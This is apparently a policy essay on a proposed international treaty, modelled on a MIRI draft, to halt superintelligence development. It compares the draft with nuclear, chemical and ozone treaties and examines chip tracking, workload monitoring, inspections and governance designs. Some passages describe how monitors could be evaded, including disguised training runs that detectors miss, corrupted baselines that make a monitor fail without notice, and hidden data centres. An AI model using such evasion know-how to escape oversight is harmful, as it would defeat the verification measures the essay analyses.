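Inspections surely helped the chemical weapons convention work better than the biological one, but a secret biological programme is also easier to hide. It can fit in a few buildings that look like a vaccine plant, and a small sample of a microbe can be grown into a large stock. Training a large model is currently more like making chemical weapons, since it needs a conspicuous industrial site. A finished model is more like a microbe because it is easy to hide and copy. If algorithms improved enough for a few chips to train a dangerous model,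 training would be as hard to police as a biological weapons programme.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and spray cans. At first it required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments then tightened it repeatedly, in part through a procedure that lets them adjust the limits without a new treaty. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*.

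The Montreal Protocol included three provisions that encouraged countries to join. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, so those countries risked losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries had an extra ten years to comply, and from 1991 a Multilateral Fund paid their added costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion.

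Countries report their own production and trade of CFCs, but scientists can also measure these gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell again.

A treaty on superintelligence could copy the trade rules almost directly. Nearly all advanced chips come through a few companies, so members could refuse to sell them to non-members. A fund could likewise pay for secure data centres in poorer member countries. However, an illegal training run leaves nothing in the atmosphere to measure. Industry also had a much easier choice in 1987. The American firm DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could develop and sell substitutes. AI companies could sell specialised tools, but many of their investors are paying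 for general systems that keep improving, and nothing could replace those systems under a halt.

### Do treaties work in general?

These cases are a poor sample because they are famous. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of whether treaties achieve their aims, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and they covered 53 treaties, as one of the researchers told the magazine Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?*. Because the studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade, the team converted the results to a common scale before comparing them.

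Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime matters showed no significant benefit. In those fields, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also tended to do better. Studies found larger effects when treaties were signed than after they were ratified or entered into force.

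This is discouraging for anyone who hopes inspections alone will make an AI treaty work. But some individual treaties succeeded, including the Montreal Protocol, even though its category showed no measurable benefit overall. Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that many treaties may not have been studied rigorously enough. The sample excludes treaties between only two countries, such as INF and New START, which are among the closest precedents for an agreement between the United States and China.

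A deeper problem is that governments choose which treaties to join. Those that already intend to comply are more likely to sign, so a treaty can look effective without changing anyone's conduct. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined a commitment that members of the International Monetary Fund can make not to restrict certain foreign payments. The countries that made it differed from the rest in ways researchers could not observe, and these differences made them more likely to comply anyway. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that von Stein's method rested on strong assumptions. They matched similar countries with each other and still found that the commitment had a substantial effect.

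Selection of this kind usually makes treaties look more effective than they are, in which case their real effects would be even weaker than the meta-analysis suggests. It can also make treaties look less effective if governments with bad records sign for the prestige. That may explain one of the study's strangest results, an association between the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and more child labour. The finding on enforcement also has a selection problem, because states may agree to penalties mainly when they expect to comply.

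The same difficulty affects research on the NPT. Of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed or no effects. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu as the most advanced. They compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join, and estimated a 1.14% chance that a member would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year, against 6.65% for a non-member. If those rates stayed constant for a decade, about 11% of members and half of non-members would pursue nuclear weapons at some point in that time. The comparison cannot be perfect, though, because governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide it.

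The NPT's history also complicates the finding on enforcement, since the treaty has no penalties of its own. Governments acted on information from IAEA inspections with sanctions and threats of force. I think inspections help when someone is prepared to act on what they reveal.

### How AI differs

The table compares the earlier regimes with the MIRI draft.

| Regime | Who checks | Built-in reward or penalty | Who makes the restricted thing | Its commercial value | How easily it spreads |
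|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | An international authority that would also own or manage the dangerous plants | Punishment without a veto | Governments | Low for bombs, high hopes for nuclear power | Slowly |
| NPT | IAEA | Access to peaceful technology | Governments | Low for bombs, high for nuclear power | Slowly, because weapons material is hard to make |
| INF, START I, New START | Each side checks the other | Only the other side's restraint | Governments and their contractors | Almost none | Slowly |
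| CWC | OPCW | Trade limits and loss of voting rights | Governments, using chemicals that industry also makes | Low for weapons, high for ordinary chemicals | Fairly easily, in small amounts |
| BWC | Nobody | None of its own | Governments | Low for weapons, high for medicine | Easily, because microbes multiply |
| Montreal Protocol | Countries report, and scientists measure the air | Trade limits and a fund | Private companies | High, but substitutes existed | Slowly, because production needs factories |
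| MIRI draft | American, Chinese and coalition inspectors | Access to AI infrastructure, backed by sanctions | Mostly private companies | Very high | Slowly for chips, almost instantly for models |

A treaty can reach private companies through national law, as the CWC and the Montreal Protocol both did. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, analysed 128 arms control agreements and found no sign that strict verification requirements deterred states from ratifying. They caution that this may not hold for AI, because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules. A treaty that covered every country with large data centres would leave companies few places to go, but one that began with a small group of countries would leave them more.

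AI also changes faster than anything these treaties limited. Twenty-five kilograms of weapons-grade uranium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970, but a fixed limit on training compute would permit more dangerous systems as algorithms improved. The CWC covers new chemicals by banning them according to their intended purpose, though inspectors can recognise a shell full of sarin more easily than they can tell what a model is for.

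The commercial stakes are also higher than under earlier treaties. No company lost its main business when the superpowers scrapped their missiles, and chemical firms could keep selling almost everything they made. A halt would deny the leading AI companies the product they are racing to build, and their governments would give up the growth and military advantages they expect from it.

AI models can be copied, which may be the hardest difference from earlier technologies to overcome. When the OPCW watched a country burn its declared nerve gas, it could be sure that gas was gone. But a company can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few hard drives, and the inspectors can't prove that no copy exists. A treaty could still control the chips needed to run the model at scale, but it would have the best chance of working if it prevented the model from being trained.

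## How could countries check that others comply?

Verification, or checking that countries comply, would centre on AI chips. Countries would need to keep new chips from disappearing, find those already hidden, and make sure that known chips are not used for anything forbidden. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of these to fail if dangerous models come to need less computation. The MIRI draft therefore combines several kinds of check.

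| Check | What it could detect | Does it work today? | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Chips that go missing before installation | Mostly, if governments admit inspectors | Customers and production volumes |
| Declaring data centres | Gaps between a country's register and other records | Yes, for large sites | Location and size of strategic sites |
| Monitoring chip use | Forbidden training on declared chips | Only with inspectors on site | Companies' workloads, perhaps military ones |
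| Inspecting training code | Unapproved methods | Yes, for runs that developers report | Algorithms and data |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret purchases and hiring | Yes, for large projects | Agencies' sources and methods |
| Interviews with researchers | Forbidden research | Partly, since people can lie | Unrelated work and private lives |
| Whistleblowing | Anything an insider knows | Only where insiders can report safely | Informants' identities and other state secrets |

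### Following chips from the factory

Monitoring would begin when factories make a chip's processor and its high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and continue until the chip is installed in a declared data centre. Governments would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the coalition's technical body would have to approve each move. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

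This is plausible because few companies can make the parts. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging chip industry. TSMC's records would not cover those chips, so foreign inspectors would have to enter Chinese factories.

Export controls offer some experience of tracking chips after sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. It treats shipping documents as weak evidence and visits by inspectors as strong evidence, provided the inspectors confirm that the machines are real. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China, allegedly using non-working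 replicas to fool inspectors. Another option is to ask owners at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips.

A less intrusive method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective. However, the chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart doubted in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined government. The method may therefore be good enough to catch smugglers but too weak for a treaty between rival powers.

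### Declared and hidden data centres

Each government would give the technical body a register of its large chip clusters, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors could compare the register with sales records and satellite images.

Outsiders already know who owns most of the world's frontier AI chips, but they know much less about where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large, visible data centres, and the ones it found held 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

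Satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, because these draw about 10 megawatts of power and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Software written by Joshua Clymer to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above that power level in its sample and missed all four below it. Yet 1,000 H100s running at full speed would need only about 12 days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The evidence for the 10,000 figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government tried to hide them.

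The coalition would depend heavily on national intelligence agencies to detect what satellites miss, since they can track purchases, recruitment and communications. The draft borrows a rule from Cold War treaties that forbids countries from interfering with each other's satellites and similar monitoring methods, or deliberately hiding things from them. Agencies would worry about revealing their sources and methods. The technical body promises confidentiality, but Article X also requires it to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Read literally, this would require the technical body to show China a report from Japan about a suspicious site in China.

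### Are the chips training a model or running one?

Companies use the same chips to train models and to run them, but training requires the chips to exchange far more data. Inspectors could therefore slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and slow links to everything else. The group could still send text to users, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run. Operators could also declare each job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of jobs to see whether the results matched. Inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

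In 2026 several researchers tested whether measurements of a chip's activity could reveal training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two studies in which software learned from labelled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp measured electrical current and reached 97% accuracy on families of models new to the software. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own sensors and reached 98% across nine types of chip. Detection fell sharply, in one case to 43%, when the researchers disguised training in ways the software had not learned to recognise.

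Kimpson tried the opposite: the software learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. A probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including disguised training. Run as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

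These are impressive results, but they come from one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot has. One false alarm is also too few to establish a reliable rate. If every chip in a data centre of 100,000 produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour, so they would have to combine the signals from many chips. A bigger concern is that the software learns from a recording of permitted work, and if that recording is corrupt, the monitor can fail to detect training without any sign that something is wrong.

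In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device to help inspectors check a data centre's work without seeing all of it. The device would record a hash of all the data entering or leaving the data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. The operator would keep the data and the inspectors would keep only the hashes, but they could later pick records at random to check in a secure facility. If the operator had falsified a share *p* of the records, *k* random checks would catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one record in a thousand false, 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance, however much traffic the data centre handled. Nobody has built the device yet. It would make it difficult to get the results of a secret computation out of the building,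 but it would not stop the computation itself.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. These include tamper-resistant counters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), catching violations ten times sooner typically costs about ten times as much.

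Until the technology matures, inspectors would have to work inside the data centres. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, Article VII would require the operator to switch them off. This rule is sensible because it puts the burden of uncertainty on companies, but it would not help if a monitor failed without anyone noticing. The draft is more lenient with sensitive sites such as military data centres, where automated monitoring could partly replace foreign inspectors. The sites where a government might most easily hide a project would then rely more on the least developed methods.

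### Code, researchers and whistleblowers

Inspectors who checked a developer's training code could not take data or storage devices out of the building. But the technical body would also have to share everything they learned with Washington and Beijing, so a French company might reasonably fear that its methods would reach two foreign governments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an AI system could read the code and report only violations. Inspectors would then need to know that the system had seen all the code and that nobody could trick it.

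Forbidden research is harder to detect than forbidden training. Scher cites an analysis of the new techniques in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created about half of the techniques with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep twice that many unmonitored. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers who wanted to advance the most capable models would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice. But satellites and power meters would detect little of the early work.

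The checks would therefore have to focus on people. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including stationing auditors permanently inside AI companies, as the United States already does with inspectors at nuclear power plants. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and track where they worked. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent mistreatment, but its presence would discourage the researcher from revealing a state secret. Making the research a crime might achieve more than any interview. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative.

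If AI systems come to do most of the research, there will be fewer people to interview. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, but monitoring them intensively raises fewer objections about rights.

Whistleblowers may be the best hope of exposing a secret government project, because such projects need many staff, some of whom may fear what they are building. The MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors, officials and others who report a violation in good faith, as well as their families. Governments could not dismiss or imprison them, and secrecy agreements could not stop them from reporting. Other countries would offer asylum and safe travel.

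A government that breaks the treaty in secret is unlikely to honour its promise to protect anyone who reveals it, and asylum helps only people who can leave the country. Money might persuade more people to take the risk. The American securities regulator gives informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty offers no such reward, and Scher and colleagues note that people might see one as paying citizens to turn against their own country.

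### How much checking would be enough?

Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification and enforcement should make violations many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A run that would have taken three months would then take more than 25 years. Nobody has shown that the available checks would achieve this aim.

The MIRI draft's 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would slow a company by a factor of 100 if it could otherwise have used 1,600 chips. A government that hid 1,000 chips would face much less delay. Better algorithms would also shorten the delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a hundredfold delay would disappear in a little over four years if the limits on research failed.

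### Who can order a challenge inspection?

If intelligence or an informant points to an undeclared site, inspectors need to see it quickly. Under the MIRI draft, any party may request a challenge inspection. Once the coalition's executive council called for one, the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another country could watch the site and search anyone leaving. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

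The executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's. If Brazil suspected a secret project in Nevada, it would need US consent for an inspection. Even after approval, the inspected country would have a say in choosing the inspectors. Declared data centres would have continuous monitoring anyway, so the veto would matter most for undeclared sites, where the other checks are weakest.

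The drafters modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its most important feature, which is that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of the executive council votes to stop it. The suspected country therefore cannot block it alone. That rule remains untested. Even so, Scher, the MIRI draft's lead author, has since cited the convention's lack of any right of refusal as a model for international searches of suspected AI projects.

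One argument for the veto is that the two governments may refuse to sign a treaty that opens their most secret sites to a foreign vote. The Soviet Union's refusal to give up its veto helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Even with a veto, each government would keep its own intelligence effort, and blocking an inspection would look suspicious. But governments have innocent reasons to keep foreigners out of military sites, so a refusal would be weak evidence of cheating.

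The chemical rule would not work unchanged in a council of two, because excluding the suspected country from the vote would leave only its rival. It would be simpler to let the United States and China inspect each other without a vote, up to the annual limit. New START gave each side a similar quota, although only for declared sites. If the council later gained enough members, it could adopt the chemical rule for everyone. Without a change of this kind, the draft's most direct check on secret projects could not be used against the two countries most able to run one.

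### AI agents that obey the treaty

Governments might accept less monitoring if their own AI systems refused to break the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that would follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. For example, an agent managing a government data centre would refuse to start a forbidden training run. The article argues that this would make governments' promises more credible and prevent their agents from exploiting legal loopholes. It covers only agents that states deploy, but private companies do most of the training today.

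Chip monitors may be able to distinguish training a model from running one, but detecting whether a running model is doing forbidden research is much harder. Agents that refused to do such research would partly make up for this weakness.

But other countries would still need to confirm that the agent in use was the obedient version and that nobody had retrained it. That would probably require the access to chips that the proposal was supposed to reduce. Scher and Thiergart thought a similar idea was probably feasible for the AI systems of 2024 after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems because it resembles the general problem of making AI do what people intend. If developers could reliably make a superintelligence obey a treaty, they would already have solved much of the problem that the treaty is meant to address. For less capable systems,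 the idea could add a safeguard in data centres that inspectors already monitor, but a government with a secret site would have no reason to use obedient agents there.

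## Who would join, and who would decide?

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the only members of the executive council, so either could block an inspection. Other proposals would spread power more widely through elections, weighted votes or a United Nations agency. A workable design has to cover most of the world's AI chips and take effect before anyone builds superintelligence. It also has to give poorer countries enough say that they will accept rules on a technology most of them do not make.

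### A council of two

Any country could join the treaty in the MIRI draft, but a two-member council would make nearly all the decisions. The council would set policy and the budget, and appoint the director-general who runs the technical body. New measures would need both members' agreement, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The two could also amend the treaty without the other parties' consent. Those parties could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, and the council could invite some of them to its debates, but they would have no vote. The council members would cover the whole regular budget.

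Scher and colleagues argue that no AI agreement would work without the United States and China, and that a body can change its rules faster when fewer governments have to agree. They expect that other states with significant power or leverage over AI may gain seats on the council, but MIRI's summary says it would have only those two members "initially and perhaps ultimately". A new seat would need an amendment, which either founder could block, so China could keep Japan out, for example. The drafters say their council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors", but the NPT has no board. They presumably mean the IAEA's, which is a poor precedent for a council of two members with vetoes because it has 35 members and can decide by vote.

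This design's main strength is the hardware it would cover. In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, about 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China, although the dataset covered at most a fifth of the world's total. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies joined, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI chips. That depends on the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which supply essential machines, memory and processors but would have no vote.

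A treaty that needs only two governments could also start quickly if both wanted it. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that the United States and China could make an AI deal work, even though American trade restrictions on China often failed. Firms rerouted trade around those restrictions, whereas the developers of advanced models are still few and close to their governments. The argument is less convincing for chips, which smugglers already get past export controls.

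It is unclear whether the two rivals would want a treaty. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement with wartime alliances between enemies. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. But those allies faced an enemy that was already attacking. Under a halt, each government's main fear would be that its partner was secretly building the forbidden system. The essay also concedes that coalitions "only last so long as their threat does". The Chinese civil war resumed soon after Japan's defeat. A halt might have to last for decades, and if it worked, there would be no visible disaster to remind governments why they had agreed.

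### An agency run by all its members

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier text from the book's website, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. All parties would meet in a conference at least once a year to decide policy and the budget, with one vote each. They would also elect ten of the 15 members of an executive council, with seats shared among the world's regions. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France.

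None of the five great powers on the 15-member council would have a veto. A majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, and two-thirds could appoint the director-general, so the ten elected members could do either even if all five great powers objected. Poorer countries would have influence, and they would pay less because contributions would follow a scale based on the UN's.

This agency might act faster than the council of two, but it would take longer to set up. If members could not agree on an urgent change to a computation limit, they would vote after 24 hours, and no single government could block the change. Amending the treaty itself would be much harder, since any party could block an amendment. Governments might also refuse to join. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto for the Baruch Plan, and the United States has been wary of bodies that can outvote it. The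 United States stayed out of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea largely because of the rules on deep-sea mining. Governments rewrote those rules in 1994 and guaranteed it a seat on the seabed council, but the Senate has still not approved the treaty. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI agency, it would cover only a small share of the world's chips.

### A constitutional convention

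The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a small Italian nonprofit, considered ordinary treaty talks too slow and too easy to block. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) proposed a convention with a fixed timetable, modelled on the one that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. Powerful states would have more say in the drafting and receive a larger share of AI's benefits. *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention* (Guerreschi and Savio) suggested that as few as seven countries could start the process. The charter would become binding once 65% of the participating states had ratified it.

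The campaign's 2024 text, *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*, would initially weight votes by population and GDP, but it gives no formula. If population and GDP counted equally and every country took part, the United States would have roughly 15% of the votes, China 17% and India 11%. The United States and China together would hold about a third, too little to block a simple majority. Populous poor countries would have considerable influence, but small countries would have almost none.

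The American precedent is less helpful than it looks. The Articles of Confederation, which then joined the 13 states, required every state to consent to any change. The convention that drafted the Constitution avoided this requirement through Article VII, which made ratification by nine states enough to establish the Constitution "between the States so ratifying the Same". New Hampshire became the ninth in June 1788. The Constitution did not yet bind Virginia or New York, which ratified within weeks, or North Carolina, which waited until November 1789. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, more than a year after the new government began work, and gave in by 34 votes to 32 after the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

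So the rule of nine stopped a reluctant state from holding up the others, but it did not bind that state. Treaties work the same way. If 65 of 100 countries ratified an AI charter and the United States and China did not, companies in those two countries could keep training larger models. Rhode Island was also tiny and surrounded by states that had already joined, so a better comparison for an AI treaty without the superpowers would be a union that started without Virginia, the most populous state, and most of the other economically important states.

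The 13 states also had a common congress and had just won a war together. Their new government could tax people and enforce laws on them directly. Guerreschi also cites Switzerland, whose 1848 constitution bound the cantons that voted against it, but most of those cantons had just lost a civil war.

The campaign has since changed its strategy. In January 2025 Guerreschi warned against leaving the treaty to the United States and China, because other countries would refuse to comply with strict bans they had not helped to write. By the end of that year the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI had stopped seeking support from many states and was trying to reach the people who influence President Trump. In 2026 Guerreschi wrote that even a perfect treaty with 100 signatories would not matter without the United States and China. Both of his warnings were probably right, because the superpowers have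 to join, but other countries may not obey a treaty that those two wrote alone.

### Starting with the United Nations or the middle powers

Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both served on the UN's AI advisory body, call for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. The agency would gather evidence, support common standards for safety tests, share information about risks and help governments learn to regulate. It would not license every model, and they do not propose that it ban superintelligence. They say willing countries could start without the United States and China, which "should not be permitted to hold the entire process hostage". The possible founders they name include Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states.

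Every country has a seat at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which none of the other designs guarantees at the outset. But the UN is slow, and the dialogue first met in July 2026, almost a year after the General Assembly agreed to it. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* calls international efforts so far, including the UN's, "mostly disjointed and reactive".

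A new body would also need some way to make companies and countries comply. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, argues that effective bodies control something others cannot do without, as ICANN does by coordinating the internet's address system. Bayer wants the European Union to start an organisation of governments and AI companies that would control access to high-capability APIs, the software connections through which other programs use a model. Members would agree only on preventing catastrophe, leaving out human rights because governments disagree about them. The scheme could make a dangerous model harder to use after its release, but it would not stop a company from training one and running it inside its own data centre.

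Middle powers, countries with significant economic or technological power that are not superpowers, control stronger bottlenecks. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chip-making machines, and South Korea produces most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Middle powers can also act together, as 21 countries and the European Commission did in September 2026 when they called for mandatory testing. In principle, they could refuse to supply anyone who trained models above a limit. But their best customers are American, and the United States could threaten each of them separately. The United States also has leverage over ASML, whose most advanced machines use light sources made by an American subsidiary.

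| Design | Who decides | Source of power | AI chips covered | Speed | Say for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of two | The United States and China, each with a veto | Control of most chips | Most, if allied suppliers join | Fast to set up if the two agree, but either can block later decisions | Almost none |
| Agency with an elected council | A majority of 15 members | Members' control of chips | Most, but only if both superpowers join | Slow to set up, fast to act | One vote each, and some council seats |
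| Constitutional convention | States, with votes weighted by population and GDP | A charter that binds those who ratify | Few without the superpowers | Untested for a treaty of this kind | Large for populous countries, tiny for small ones |
| UN agency | Probably all members | Expertise and reputation | None directly | Slow, unless a small group starts it | A seat for each |
| Middle-power agreement | The founding countries | Chip-making machines, memory and markets | Few installed chips, but essential suppliers | Could start soon | Depends on the founders |

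The council of two is the only design that covers most of the chips from the start, so it is the most plausible starting point. But it treats other countries unfairly, which is also a practical weakness. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that rules are legitimate only if those expected to comply had some part in shaping them, and notes that the nuclear treaty and its inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends. A reasonable compromise would let the United States and China keep their vetoes over any loosening of the training limits, while a conference of all parties controlled the money and decided who got access to shared computing. The countries that make essential parts for chips should also have seats on the council, because the treaty could not work without them.

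### What could draw countries in

A country that stayed out of the treaty would still be safer if everyone else stopped building superintelligence. The treaty therefore has to offer members something that outsiders cannot get. MIRI suggests access to the coalition's data centres for beneficial uses, along with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. The United States and China would do much of the early monitoring, when it costs most, so countries that joined later would pay less. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips, and members might ban imports of their AI services.

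These offers are vaguer than those of the Montreal Protocol, whose fund paid poorer countries' added costs. MIRI names no sum and no minimum amount of computing. Access to models may also do little for poorer countries, because anyone can already download many of the ones that would stay legal. These countries are more likely to lack chips and reliable electricity, so they might prefer a monitored data centre on their own territory, which would also leave them less dependent on others. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that countries relying on AI under American or Chinese control expose their economies and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. Relying on shared computing in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would expose them in the same way.

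Guerreschi's campaign made a bigger offer in 2024. Members would share a public-private laboratory costing at least $15 billion, and the first seven states and AI companies to join would get temporary economic and political advantages. Such a laboratory is hard to combine with a halt, because it could give members the cutting-edge AI that the campaign promised only if it were exempt from the limits on everyone else. Members would then be building what they had forbidden to others.

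For richer middle powers, security may be the better reason to join. A halt would protect them both from an uncontrolled superintelligence and from one that somebody else controlled. But Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States beat China and use that help to gain influence. It expects American companies to build superintelligence, and imagines the United States producing 99% of the world's output. A government that believed this might well prefer a share of the gains to a treaty that gave them up. But a country that dominant would no longer need its allies, so they would have no way to make it keep its promises. Under a halt they would at least keep their current bargaining power.

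### How Taiwan could take part

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it probably could not join as an ordinary party. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China, which claims Taiwan, would almost certainly reject a treaty that listed it as one. China might say that its own ratification covered Taiwan, since a treaty normally binds a party across its entire territory. But China has no authority over TSMC's factories and could not get inspectors into them.

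Scher and colleagues suggest copying the way Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and Taiwan says it considers itself bound by the principles of the NPT. For AI, Taiwan could make a similar declaration and sign an inspection agreement with the United States and the coalition's technical body. Taiwan would then pass its own laws on chip factories, and China would not have to treat it as a state.

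Taiwan's government signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the United Nations, so the drafters are not quite right to describe Taiwan as following the treaty without having signed it. The inspections after it lost that seat in 1971 continued an existing commitment, whereas an AI agreement would have no earlier commitment to build on. Taiwan also worked secretly on nuclear weapons. In 1988 a senior scientist defected to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down a research reactor. American pressure probably did as much as the legal arrangement to keep Taiwan from building a bomb.

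An AI version would require more of Taiwan, because the MIRI draft gives China everything the technical body learns, which could include details of TSMC's output and customers. Taiwan could reasonably insist on inspectors from third countries who reported only the number of chips made and where they went. That would mean changing the draft. Taiwan would probably also want security assurances before letting a coalition led partly by China supervise its chip industry, because its importance as a chip supplier gives other countries a reason to defend it.

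### Would the treaty help authoritarian governments?

Governments would have to gather AI chips into monitored sites, watch training runs and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that some could misuse these powers. A government might, for example, label a critic's work as forbidden research or use its list of AI researchers to stop them from leaving the country. The council would answer to no court or assembly, and one of its two members is a one-party state.

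The drafters reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight, and it might never be possible to remove them. A halt would give countries time to build institutions that could prevent this. The drafters add that many of the powers would not be new, because the United States already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They think that multilateral controls, narrow legal authority and transparency could reduce the risk of abuse.

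The comparison with a company's owners matters only if developers can control a superintelligence, which the drafters doubt. If they cannot, a superintelligence would leave no humans in power, and the case for accepting more surveillance rests on survival. Pointing to existing American surveillance is also unlikely to reassure people who already object to it. The MIRI draft does little to provide the safeguards that its drafters recommend. Control by two governments is barely multilateral, and the results of the technical body's model tests would be secret by default.

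Guerreschi, who also wants a treaty led by the United States and China, says it would be good only if it both prevented superintelligence and reduced the global concentration of power. He understands why many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that led to dictatorship. His coalition's strategy memo argues that careful treaty-making would probably avoid both superintelligence and dictatorship, but no government has tested the idea.

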